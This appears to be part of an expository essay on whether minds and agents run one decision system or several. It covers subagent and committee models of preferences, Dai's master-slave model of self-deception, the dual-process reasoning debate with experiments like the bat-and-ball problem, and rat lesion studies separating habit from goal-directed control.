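Suppose an animal stands between food, worth 10 to the food learner, and water, worth 10 to the water learner. It can reach either in one step, but whichever it doesn't choose will disappear. A reward that comes one step later is worth a fraction *γ* as much. If the animal goes to the food, the food learner's estimate is 10 and the water learner's is 0, so the sum is 10. If it waits for one step, the food learner's estimate assumes the animal will eat next, while the water learner's assumes it will drink next. Each estimate is 10*γ*, so the sum is 20*γ*.

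The animal therefore waits whenever *γ* is more than one half. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it keeps waiting until it dies. Either learner alone would have moved at once. A single learner with a combined reward would have moved too, because it would count only one later reward for waiting, not two.

The problem goes away if each learner estimates what will happen to its own need given what the whole animal actually does next. Waiting is then worth at most 10*γ* in total, so the animal moves. The goals stay separate, but each learner has to account for the others' influence. Dulberg and colleagues' animals were less exposed to this problem because their resources never disappeared and *γ* was exactly one half. Dulberg and colleagues also suggest replacing the plain sum with a more complex arbiter, such as another learner that changes the weight of each need as circumstances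 change.

How well separate goals work also depends on how cleanly the task divides. *Selection processes for subagents*, an essay on how training might produce parts with their own goals, suggests that several small circuits and a switch may be easier to find than one large circuit for everything. A reader gives the example of two parts that must find the combined median of two equally long lists of numbers, each part holding one list. If the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, the first part can report its largest number and the second its smallest, and the median is halfway between 3 and 10. If the lists overlap heavily, neither part can tell which of its numbers matter without comparing them with the other's.

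The needs in the grid world were like the lists that don't overlap, because each level depended only on its own resource. The needs affected each other only because the animal couldn't be in two corners at once. In a real body, though, eating salt makes an animal thirsty. A food learner whose reward doesn't depend on the water level would keep favoring salty food, and only the sum across learners would counteract this.

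### A committee with vetoes

Goals can also stay separate when the agent chooses, if there is no common measure for adding them up. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* considers an agent that works like a committee. In the version described here, the agent makes a change only if at least one member gains and none loses, so each member has a veto.

Suppose the walker from earlier holds permit C, for a towpath, and can swap it for permit A, for the woodland path, or permit B, for the road. One part of her cares about safety and the other about getting home early. They value the permits as follows:

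| Permit | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A (woodland path) | 2 | 9 |
| B (road) | 9 | 2 |
| C (towpath) | 4 | 4 |

She keeps whichever option she starts with. If she holds C, the safety part vetoes switching to A and the speed part vetoes switching to B. If she holds A, the speed part vetoes both alternatives, and if she holds B, the safety part vetoes both.

A trader can't pump money out of her. Each swap she accepts makes at least one part better off and neither worse off, so it raises the sum of their values. Ending up with her original permit and less money would lower that sum, so no series of swaps she accepts can leave her there. The same reasoning applies to committees of any size.

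Yet no single utility function over the permits describes her choices. She keeps A when someone offers her B, and keeps B when someone offers her A. A single system that made these choices would have to value the two equally. Suppose A now comes with a free breakfast, raising its value to 3 for safety and 10 for speed. She will swap plain A for this improved version, so a system that valued A and B equally should also swap B for it. But the safety part vetoes that swap, because its value would fall from 9 to 3. Her preferences are *incomplete*, which means that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

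*Selection processes for subagents*, which summarises Wentworth's essay, compares such an agent to a financial market. Each trade leaves every party at least as well off, so nobody can lead the market through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. But the outcome depends on who owned what at the start, and in general no single utility function explains it. If coherence only means avoiding a sure loss, committees and markets can be coherent without being unified.

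In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell reply that such a committee still has a reason to become a single agent, because its members can gain by making an agreement in advance. Suppose the permit office will offer the walker either A or B tomorrow, with equal probability. If both parts keep their vetoes, she will refuse the offer and each part will get 4. If they give up their vetoes tonight and agree to accept whichever permit comes, each part has an even chance of getting 9 or 2, an average of 5.5.

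Both parts can gain from the agreement even when the odds are uneven. If *p* is the probability that the offer is A, the speed part gains when 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 4, and the safety part gains when 2*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 4. Both conditions hold when *p* is between 2/7 and 5/7, or roughly 29 to 71 per cent. This doesn't require comparing the two parts' scales, since each part only compares the gamble with what it has now.

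Once the agreement is in place, the walker behaves like one agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two values,

$$U(x) = \lambda\,u_{\text{safety}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{speed}}(x)$$

with *λ* equal to one half in this case. A and B then score 5.5 each and C scores 4, so she has a complete ranking. The committee avoided losses for certain, but its vetoes were costing it an expected gain.

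The agreement doesn't always help. If the towpath were worth 6 to each part instead of 4, neither would trade it for an even chance of 9 or 2, which averages 5.5. A part may also agree tonight and want to back out tomorrow. If the office offers the woodland path, the safety part will get 2 instead of the towpath's 4, and would veto that path if it still could. The agreement therefore needs some way to bind the parts to it.

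A designer can enforce the agreement by building it into the agent. But she could also give the agent the combined ranking from the start and leave out the committee. In the designer's case, then, Wentworth and Lorell's reply comes close to a defence of the unified design. It is less clear what could enforce such an agreement in a person, whose parts (if she has any) never negotiated one. *Selection processes for subagents* doubts that the parts of a human brain would combine into something that reliably pursued human values, even if they all became more intelligent and better at communicating.

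A reader of that essay suggests that such conflicts may arise without separate parts. A whole future is too complicated to think about all at once, so people form preferences about thoughts that each cover one aspect of it. The walker may like the woodland path when she thinks about supper and dislike it when she thinks about snakes. On this view, "safety" and "speed" are names for what she is attending to. One decision system could produce both preferences, and considering both aspects before choosing would be a better remedy than a negotiated agreement.

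### A part that doesn't know the plan

In all these cases the separate goals compete openly. Another explanation of divided minds is that one part benefits from keeping its goals secret from another. Wei Dai's essay *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes a simple imaginary agent of this kind, with an unconscious part, which Dai calls the master, and a conscious part, the slave.

The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power. The conscious part chooses every action, so the unconscious part can influence what the agent does only by rewarding or punishing the conscious part with pleasure and pain, and by changing what the conscious part values for its own sake. The conscious part wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has made it want, but it normally doesn't know where these wants came from.

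The agent might become obsessed with number theory because being a famous mathematician would bring status. When a better route to status appears, it suddenly finds abstract mathematics pointless and takes up politics. It can honestly deny that it ever wanted status, since the part that produces its speech has no access to that aim. It can also seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons, then lose interest in altruism once its power is secure. It enjoys pleasure but refuses to have its brain wired for constant pleasure, because that would bring it little sex, status or power.

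Dai's agent has two sets of goals but, by the definition used here, only one decision system, because only the conscious part turns information into a choice of action. The unconscious part changes the goals that the conscious part uses to choose. Dai considers the view that the conscious part is just a subroutine that serves the unconscious part's goals, and the opposite view, that only the conscious part's preferences count because only it is conscious. He offers the model as a test for anyone trying to work out what a person "really" wants, and he leaves open whether the answer should come from one part, the whole, or a compromise.

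The same uncertainty affects any claim that this is a better design. Livnat and Pippenger judge by the designer's single purpose, and Dulberg and colleagues could measure how far each animal strayed from its ideal levels. Whenever the conscious part of Dai's agent gives up a project it loved in exchange for status, the agent succeeds by the unconscious part's standards, but the conscious part might have considered this a disaster if it had known about the trade.

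Readers point out ways the model doesn't match people well. If the unconscious part could switch off pain whenever that was useful, torture wouldn't hurt. Few people gain enough status from mathematics to explain how much talent has gone into it. One reader mentions Isaac Newton, who gained great status but had no children. Another suggests that human obsessions are side effects of a general tendency to pay sustained attention to whatever one's society encourages, which would explain the variety of human interests without a hidden planner. Dai also acknowledges that his model ignores akrasia.

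Alexander tried to fill that gap by giving the unconscious part some control over behaviour. The conscious part forms admirable intentions, which make a good impression, and the unconscious part often prevents the person from acting on them. He describes two pressures that would sustain this arrangement. People who couldn't show good intentions would do badly with others, and people who never acted on the intentions they showed wouldn't convince anyone. One of his inspirations was a complaint that many people volunteered to help a research institute but few followed through on the projects they received. He had noticed the same habit in himself.

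Both models draw on an older idea about self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in the 1970s that people deceive others better when they also deceive themselves, because a person who doesn't know his real motives can't reveal them. The economist Robin Hanson, whose writings Dai credits as his main inspiration, has used similar reasoning to explain many everyday motives.

A little arithmetic shows when such a division would pay. Suppose that other people's trust is worth *b* to an agent, that keeping its promises costs *h*, and that getting caught in a lie costs *r* and also loses it the trust. If others detect a deliberate lie with probability *q*, a unified agent that lies can expect (1 − *q*)*b* − *qr*, and a unified agent that is honest gets *b* − *h*. A divided agent makes promises that it sincerely believes, so nobody detects a lie, but its conscious part sometimes insists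 on keeping them. If that costs *k* on average, the agent gets *b* − *k*. Division beats both alternatives when

$$k < h \quad \text{and} \quad k < q(b+r)$$

Let *b* be 10, *r* 20, *h* 6 and *k* 3. If others detect 30 per cent of lies (*q* = 0.3), the liar gets 1, the honest agent 4 and the divided agent 7. If they detect only 5 per cent, the liar gets 8.5, which is more than the divided agent. The two do equally well at 10 per cent. The earlier objection that evolution could more easily have produced better liars amounts to claiming that *q* could have fallen below 10 per cent with little disadvantage. The calculation also assumes that people can't learn to distrust sincere promises. If they noticed that sincere people often fail to deliver, trust would be worth less to the divided agent.

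Nobody in the discussion of Alexander's essay had measurements of any of these quantities, and one reader called the theory a "just so" story, an evolutionary explanation that fits the facts but has no independent support. Others questioned its scope, noting that some people are openly selfish and even talk about it in public, and that in some groups conspicuous altruism can get a person expelled. One critic accepted that the brain has something like a public relations department but compared consciousness to a business park where that department is one of many tenants. For example, a person absorbed in a book stops noticing background noise, which has little to do with impressing anyone.

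Alexander replied that his theory predicts something different from the view that consciousness exists for reflection. If he is right, the reasons people give should match their decisions only loosely, and should often look like justifications made up afterwards. But a poor memory for one's own reasons would produce the same mismatch. Another reader suggested a more specific prediction. If good intentions are mainly for show, people should suffer less from akrasia when others will judge them by whether they reach a goal than when visible effort is enough. He wasn't sure that this was true in his own life. An experiment could give two groups the same task and deadline, and let onlookers see only the finished work in one group and only the hours spent in the other. A difference between the groups would not be enough to confirm the theory, because someone with no hidden part who cares about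 her reputation would also have more reason to finish when people see only the result.

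## Do people reason with two systems?

Psychologists who think people have two decision systems rely mainly on experiments on reasoning. In a typical experiment, a quick and tempting answer conflicts with the answer that logic or arithmetic supports. Researchers look at which answer each person gives, how quickly, and under what conditions. Critics accept most of the results but think a single system could produce them.

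### From two systems to two types

In its strong form, the claim is that the mind contains two systems and that each has a cluster of properties that go together:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Capacity | High, many operations at once | Low, one step at a time |
| Awareness | Unconscious | Conscious |
| Method | Association | Rules |
| Control | Automatic | Controlled |
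| Origin | Old, shared with other animals | Recent, distinctively human |
| Answers | Often biased | Usually correct |

The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the two labels in 1999 to bring together about a dozen theories, and by 2004 he could list 23. Evans (2008) found that theorists who mentioned these properties described them in remarkably similar ways. But agreement among theorists is not evidence that the properties occur together in people. The philosopher Richard Samuels, whom Sorensen follows, also separates the claim that the properties cluster from the claim that two mechanisms explain the clusters, and someone could accept the first claim while doubting the second.

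Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, dropped the labels and most of the list. They distinguish two types of processing. *Type 1* processing is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory. *Type 2* processing relies heavily on working memory and lets people keep an imagined situation separate from what they believe about the real one. The walker, for example, can imagine stepping over the stick and finding that it is a snake without believing that it is one. The two types typically differ in speed, awareness and accuracy, but these differences don't define them.

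On this definition, Type 1 processing consists of emotional reactions, practised skills, learned associations and perhaps some innate specialised abilities. If each of these can choose an action by its own method, people have many decision systems rather than two.

In Evans and Stanovich's *default-interventionist* account, Type 1 processing suggests an answer and Type 2 processing sometimes changes it. The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed instead that both types run from the start and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one before a person could resolve a conflict between their answers, and that working memory is too limited to use on every problem.

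### Logic against belief

Much of the evidence comes from *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive. Everything addictive could still be a cigarette.

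Across three experiments, people accepted the arguments at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, people accepted valid conclusions 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, and believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones. Logic and belief therefore both influence reasoning, but conflict between them doesn't show that people have two systems. One process could take account of both, as Evans and Stanovich accept.

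Their stronger evidence comes from experiments in which people have little time or must hold something else in memory. Under these constraints, accuracy falls and belief bias grows, as one would expect if the constraints mainly interfere with Type 2 processing. If they only made the task harder, people would guess more often, so all four percentages would move towards 50 and the effects of logic and belief would both shrink.

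This rules out guessing, but it doesn't rule out every one-system account. People might use a single process to assess first whether the conclusion is believable and then whether the argument is valid. If they were interrupted early, they would judge the argument mostly by whether they believed its conclusion.

Differences between people provide another kind of evidence. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on its other side. Only an A paired with some other number would break the rule, so the right choice is A and 7. About 10 per cent of people choose correctly. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the two symbols named in the rule.

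People with higher cognitive ability do better on this abstract version, but this link largely disappears in some versions with realistic content. Similarly, more able people resist belief bias only when the instructions tell them to reason logically. Evans and Stanovich conclude that ability helps when a problem needs working memory and the person has a reason to use it. A one-system theorist could reply that a single system would also need more of all its resources to solve a hard problem.

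### The bat and the ball

The most famous problem in this dispute is a piece of arithmetic. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? The most common answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would be $1.10 and the total $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars,

$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, \quad\text{so}\quad b = 0.05$$

On the usual two-system account of the bat-and-ball problem, System 1 produces the answer 10 cents and most people don't bother to check it. If so, getting people to check should fix most of the errors. Meyer and Frederick (2023) tested this and related ideas in 59 studies with more than 72,000 people. Many people kept their answer even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of the online participants still answered 10 cents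 after the researchers told them it was wrong.

Meyer and Frederick suggest that fast processes often override or corrupt slow ones. This is a problem for a designer who wants a second system to check the first. Suppose a fast procedure is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A check that independently misses one error in ten would reduce the error rate to 1 per cent. If the first answer distorts the check so that it misses half of the errors, the rate falls only to 5 per cent, and checking still takes time and effort.

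### Answering twice

The usual account also predicts that people who get the problem right think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this with the *two-response* method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. People answer each problem twice, first as fast as they can and then after as much thought as they like.

People have to give their first answer under conditions that leave little room for deliberation. In the version *Adieu Bias* describes, they briefly see four dots in a grid of nine squares and must remember the pattern. They have three seconds to answer the reasoning problem, and then pick out the pattern from four options. Finally, they see the problem again, with no time limit and nothing to remember.

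Bago and De Neys found that people whose final answer was right had often been right the first time. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reports the same result in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. Many good reasoners therefore started with a good intuition rather than correcting a bad one.

An invented example shows the limits of this result. Suppose that 15 of 100 people are right at first and 20 are right after unlimited time to think. Fourteen were right both times, six changed a wrong answer to a right one, and one changed a right answer to a wrong one. Then 70 per cent of those who ended up right were right from the start. But 80 people were still wrong at the end, and deliberation corrected only six of the 85 who started with a wrong answer. The 70 per cent describes only the successful reasoners, who are often a small minority in these experiments, and doesn't explain why further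 thought did so little for the rest.

Experiments that compare separate groups also find modest effects. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which such constraints lowered accuracy on a wide range of reasoning tasks from 62 to 52 per cent. The constraints thus removed only about a sixth of the correct answers, although some of the remaining ones may have been lucky guesses. Results also vary with the participants. In *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?*, average accuracy on bat-and-ball problems was 87 per cent with pen and paper and still 68 per cent under time pressure.

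People who give a tempting but wrong answer often seem to notice that something is wrong. Imagine that drawing a red marble wins a prize. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The chance of winning is 10 per cent with the small tray and 9 per cent with the large one, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. In a control version the large tray has 11 red marbles, so the tempting choice is also the right one. On problems of this kind, people who choose wrongly in the first version tend to be slower and less confident than people facing the control version. De Neys reports that this difference persists when time pressure and memory load give people little chance to deliberate, though not every study has found it.

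These results are less decisive because nobody knows exactly how short a deadline must be to prevent deliberation. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* describes an attempt to reduce the risk of deliberation by cutting the deadline from 6 to 5.5 seconds and making the pattern harder to remember, but a critic can always ask for a tighter limit. A practised person can solve the bat-and-ball problem by subtracting $1 from $1.10 and halving the remainder. If that takes two seconds and uses working memory, it is fast Type 2 processing, which Evans and Stanovich's definition allows.

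Researchers disagree about how often correct answers are intuitive. Byrd notes that Meyer and Frederick are not convinced that most are. In Byrd's own research, in which people think aloud, the share of correct answers that people reached without reflecting ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent across problems, and was highest for the bat-and-ball problem.

These findings count against what De Neys calls *exclusivity*, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the logical answer in such conflicts. He doesn't offer them as an argument for one system. One-system theories don't need this assumption, but a theory with two types of processing can also do without it.

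### Do the properties go together?

Keren and Schul argue against the strong form of the theory, in which the two systems have opposite properties. This form predicts that a fast process will also be unconscious, automatic and associative, but they argue that these properties don't reliably occur together. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer made the same point by counting the possible combinations. Six pairs of opposite properties allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and a strict two-system theory predicts that people will show only two of them.

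Melnikoff and Bargh, who gave the example of the skilled typist, call the two-part division a myth. They list four properties that are supposed to distinguish the two types of process, namely whether a process is efficient, intentional, controllable and conscious. They say that nobody has ever tested whether these go together, and *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* summarises the many mixtures they describe. For example, people wrongly judge that more English words start with K than have K as their third letter, because words that start with K come to mind more easily. They can hardly help reaching this conclusion, but they reach it only when they intend to compare the two. The process is therefore intentional, like System 2, and hard to control, like System 1.

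Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of claims that all the properties must occur together. To distinguish two types, it is enough to find one property that all members of one type have and no members of the other have. This answers Keren and Schul's objection to the clusters. It also answers most of Melnikoff and Bargh's later examples, because Evans and Stanovich had already stopped using intention, control and awareness to define the types.

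But the reply makes the theory less informative. Sorensen argues that the division was useful because it supported predictions, such as that an unconscious process is probably associative. He gives several kinds of counterexample. People judge the size of familiar numerals in about 200 milliseconds, apparently automatically, although written numerals are a recent invention. Some racial attitudes seem to be unconscious and yet follow rules. He also points out that finding automatic processes to be fast gives a theory little support, because being fast is close to what "automatic" means.

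The same worry applies to the working-memory definition. Evans and Stanovich expect Type 2 processing to be slow, to go one step at a time and to vary with intelligence. Anyone would expect the first two of processing that has to pass through a small memory store. Similarly, journeys across a city that use a narrow bridge would be slower and would happen one at a time. The distinction between these and other journeys would be real and useful, but it wouldn't mean that the city had two road networks.

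Evidence for two decision systems would have to show a difference in method. Evans and Stanovich offer one possible difference, the ability to reason about imagined situations. They also cite brain imaging in which logical and belief-based answers involve different regions, but those regions could be carrying out parts of one procedure, as the chess program's subroutines do.

### Rules and degrees

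In Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's own theory, the *unimodel*, people make every judgement the same way, by applying rules that link evidence to conclusions. Intuition and deliberation differ only in which rules people use and how hard those rules are to apply. For example, "Accept a conclusion that you already believe" is easier to apply than "Accept a conclusion if no possible case makes the premises true and the conclusion false", so someone with little time uses the easier rule.

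Evans and Stanovich answer that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so the fact that both kinds of reasoning follow rules can't settle whether two mechanisms are at work. That seems right, since two quite different computer programs also both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich add that people who solve a problem can usually describe their reasoning, but they know of nobody who has given belief bias as the reason for a wrong answer. In the selection task, people who simply choose the cards named in the rule defend their choice by appealing to logic.

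The bat-and-ball problem weakens this second reply. According to Byrd, people often know how they arrived at 10 cents, and one of Meyer and Frederick's experiments suggests that most of them subtracted $1 from $1.10. They applied an easy rule and could report it, much as the unimodel would predict.

*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, suggests that their default-interventionist model is much like the unimodel. In both, people may settle for an easy answer unless they have the motivation and capacity to think further. The remaining disagreement is over whether thinking further uses a different mechanism.

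The psychologist Magda Osman proposed in 2004 that people have one system whose representations vary in quality. A weak representation can influence behaviour without awareness, a stronger one lets a person report and control what she is doing, and a very strong one, built up by practice, runs automatically. On this view, the supposed types differ in degree rather than kind, as Varga and Hamburger (2014) describe the objection in *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing*.

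Evans and Stanovich reply that critics confuse types of processing with styles. People can use working memory with any degree of care, and questionnaires about how much someone enjoys thinking measure this style. Behaviour can vary smoothly even if there are two types of processing. In Masatlioglu and Vu's model, for example, the chance that System 2 controls a choice can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the two systems remain separate.

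The reply shows that a continuum in behaviour is compatible with two types of reasoning, but it doesn't rule out Osman's continuum in representations. The way skills change with practice gives her view some support. A learner driver has to think about changing gear and an experienced driver doesn't, but there is no obvious moment when the skill moves from one system to the other.

*How Many Minds Do We Need?* proposes a one-system theory that leaves more room for mixtures of properties. It compares the mind to a mixing board with a separate slider for each property. One system can reason consciously or unconsciously, automatically or under control, and these properties can vary independently. On this theory, we should expect the mixtures that are a problem for a two-system theory.

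According to the thesis, evidence that people hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time would also count against this theory, because a single reasoning system could not produce them. Sloman thinks people do have such beliefs, as when someone feels drawn to 10 cents while knowing that the answer is 5. The thesis argues that there is no good evidence for real contradictory beliefs, because someone can feel drawn to an answer without believing it, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. Evans and Stanovich don't think their own theory needs such contradictions, which removes a test that might have separated the two sides.

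### One dimension or two?

Many arguments for two systems depend on finding a double dissociation, in which one change in conditions affects one kind of judgement and a different change affects another. *Interactions of working and long-term memory* warns that this pattern can be misleading, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose that people give every argument a single strength *s*. They call the argument plausible if *s*, with some random variation, exceeds a low threshold, and valid if it exceeds a high one. If the variation follows a standard bell curve, the chance of a "yes" is

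$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi(s - c)$$

where *c* is the threshold and Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a given point. With thresholds of 0 and 2, the rates are:

| Strength | Call it plausible | Call it valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 84% |

Raising the strength from 0 to 1 mostly affects judgements of plausibility, and raising it from 2 to 3 mostly affects judgements of validity. Both judgements are based on this one number, but a researcher who saw only those two comparisons might conclude that each had its own process.

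*State-trace analysis* avoids this mistake by plotting one judgement against the other for every condition in the experiment. If a single quantity drives both judgements, and neither falls as that quantity rises, the points must lie on one curve that never slopes down. In the table, a set of arguments that people called plausible 98 per cent of the time and valid 16 per cent of the time would break the pattern, because the first figure requires a strength of 2 and the second a strength of 1. The method needs no assumption about the exact shape of the curve, as *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* explains in applying it to judgements of logic and belief.

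Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes used a related test in *Are There Two Processes in Reasoning?* (2018). They compared a large set of possible models with data from experiments in which people judged whether arguments were valid or merely plausible. The data ruled out every model they could test except one, which had a single dimension of argument strength and a separate threshold for each judgement. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* describes a similar theory from memory research. In that theory, people use the same memory strength to judge whether they remember a word or only find it familiar, with a stricter threshold for remembering.

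Such tests can also reject a single dimension. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* did so for judgements about what other people think, intend and feel. *Distinguishing Fast and Slow Processes in Accuracy* instead examined how accuracy relates to response time in arithmetic, chess and other tasks. Two standard one-process models didn't fit the data, and the paper's alternative separates fast responses from slow ones. A more flexible one-process model might still fit.

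Stephens and colleagues' result is the strongest quantitative evidence for the one-system side, since it rejects rival models instead of merely showing that one system could explain the data. But the number of dimensions in people's judgements can differ from the number of decision systems that produce them. If a fast process and a slow one both added to the same argument strength, the experimenter would find one dimension. A single process could also produce two dimensions if it responded separately to logic and belief. The test also compares two kinds of judgement about an argument, each of which might involve both types of processing.

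### Knowing when to think

Two-system theories also have to explain what starts deliberation. In the popular version, System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when their answers conflict. De Neys points out that this is circular, because System 2 can't detect a conflict with "10 cents" until it has worked out its own answer, which already requires deliberation.

He considers several repairs. In one, System 2 monitors with little effort and works harder when it detects a conflict. But if a little effort is enough to find the right answer, the harder work is unnecessary, and if it isn't enough, there is nothing to compare with the intuition. A third system that compares the other two would still need an answer from System 2. Running both systems all the time removes the need for a switch, but it wastes effort and makes the fast system wait for the slow one. Another possibility is that people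 never switch unless an intuition fails to appear or someone prompts them, but some people do correct their first answer without help.

In De Neys's revised model, System 1 can suggest more than one answer, including the logical one, and each suggestion has a strength. If one is much stronger than the others, the person accepts it. If two are close, she feels uncertain and starts to deliberate. One can write the condition as

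$$|I_1 - I_2| < d$$

where *I₁* and *I₂* are the strengths of the two leading intuitions and *d* is a threshold. Let *d* be 0.3. A person with a strength of 0.9 for "10 cents" and 0.2 for "5 cents" answers 10 cents without further thought. Someone with strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 stops to think. If thinking raises the strength of "5 cents" to 1, the gap reaches the threshold and she can stop.

This avoids the circle, because the trigger compares two intuitions and doesn't need an answer from deliberation. It also fits the evidence that biased reasoners sense a conflict. But it works only if the right answer is already an intuition. Someone who has never met a problem like the bat and ball may have a strong intuition for 10 cents and none for 5. Under the model, nothing would then trigger her to deliberate, yet some people in that position do.

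Practice can make the right answer intuitive. In a well-known companion to the bat-and-ball problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The right answer is 47 days, though 24 is tempting. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* is a first-person account by someone who dislikes effortful thought but finds the lily-pad answer obvious after long familiarity with exponential growth. The same person still feels a strong pull towards 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that which answer is intuitive depends on the person as well as the problem.

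Tests of the revised model have given mixed results. *The Dual Process model*, published in 2025, compared it with the classic version using a known finding about moral judgement, that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good. The researchers expected people under a memory load to call bad effects intentional more often and good ones less often, but the data only partly supported this prediction.

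A 2026 paper, *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, studied how people combine uncertain evidence, comparing those with low and high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. One model closely predicted the behaviour of people at every level, and the high scorers seemed only to use the same process more efficiently. If they thought with a different system, their choices should have followed a different pattern. Most of these conclusions about process come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The study was also correlational, so it can't show what would happen if the low scorers deliberated more.

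The paper presents this as preliminary support for "integrated" dual-process models, in which intuition and deliberation share much of their machinery. A one-system theorist could claim the same result as support. De Neys applies his criticisms and recommendations to both single-process and dual-process theories. Few specialists still defend the strong form of dual-process theory, in which there are two systems, each with a long list of properties that go together. Most accept that people sometimes use working memory to think in steps and sometimes don't. They disagree about whether this involves two mechanisms or one mechanism used in two ways, and experiments so far haven't settled the question.

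### From people to designs

Knowing whether people reason with two systems would not tell a designer what to build. If people have two, that might be because two work better, as in the rational explanation by Milli and colleagues, or because of how the brain evolved. If people have one, a second may just never have had the chance to develop.

The experiments are also a poor sample of the decisions an agent has to make, because researchers chose problems in which the tempting answer is wrong. A designer would need to know how often two procedures would disagree in ordinary life, and can't estimate that from experiments made up entirely of problems chosen to make them disagree.

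The earlier calculations left out a distinction that Evans and Stanovich draw between benign and hostile environments. Fast responses do well in a benign environment, where the agent has practised with useful cues and nobody is trying to exploit it. In a hostile one, other people learn which cues trigger the response and arrange them for their own benefit, as advertisers and supermarkets do. An agent that could rely on fast responses in a wood might therefore need a slower check in a shop, even if the decisions there were no harder.

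## Are habit and planning separate systems in the brain?

Psychologists who study reasoning can't switch off one of the two suspected systems in a healthy person to see whether the other still works, but researchers who study rats can come much closer. They usually use a simple task in which a hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops into a tray, and the rat goes to the tray and eats. The rat's behaviour looks the same whether it presses because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because it has learned to press the lever in that box regardless of what follows.

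### The devaluation test

Experimenters distinguish habit from planning by training a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then making the pellets less valuable to it while it is away from the lever. They either let it eat pellets until it no longer wants them or make it ill after it eats some. They then return it to the lever but deliver no food, so that pressing can't teach it the food's new value. If the rat now presses much less than one that still likes pellets, it was acting on what pressing leads to, and psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed. If devaluing the food makes no difference, the pressing is a habit.

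The test separates two old theories of learning. In Edward Tolman's theory, the animal learns that an action leads to an outcome. A rat should therefore press less once it no longer wants the food, and stop if pressing no longer produces any (Drummond and Niv, 2024). In Edward Thorndike's theory, a reward such as food strengthens a link between a situation and a response but isn't part of what the rat learns, so a change in the food's value should have no immediate effect on pressing.

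Each theory seems to be right at a different stage of training. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food they no longer want, but after long training they often keep pressing. In 1985, however, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla did not find this change in rats that pressed several levers for several rewards.

### Damage with opposite effects

In 2003, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau looked for the parts of the brain responsible for the change. They damaged the prelimbic cortex in some rats and the neighbouring infralimbic cortex in others, both at the front of the brain, and gave a third group sham surgery. Each rat then earned about 500 rewards with a lever in one box and 50 with a different lever in another box, so it had one well-practised response and one fairly new one. One lever produced pellets and the other sugar solution. Before the tests, the rats had an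 hour of free access to one of the two foods.

The 27 rats that the researchers analysed behaved as follows:

| | Newer response | Well-practised response |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | Goal-directed | Habit |
| Prelimbic damage | Habit | Habit |
| Infralimbic damage | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

The damage changed whether losing interest in the food affected the rats' pressing. It didn't stop them from losing interest, since all three groups ate far more of the other food when they had the choice.

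This double dissociation is better evidence for two systems than a difference in speed, which a single procedure with adjustable effort could also produce. It is also better evidence than the effect of damage to a single area. If we knew only that prelimbic damage abolishes planning, the reason might be that planning is harder and so fails first in any injured brain. But infralimbic damage left the rats more responsive to the food's value than healthy rats, which a general impairment wouldn't do.

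Rats with either kind of damage learned to press as quickly as the others, so each kind of control can apparently work without the other. This bears on one of the two most important questions in the test for counting decision systems. A follow-up suggests that both kinds can also be present at once. Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex in rats that had already formed a habit, and the rats' pressing became goal-directed again. The rats must still have known what the lever was for while habit controlled their behaviour.

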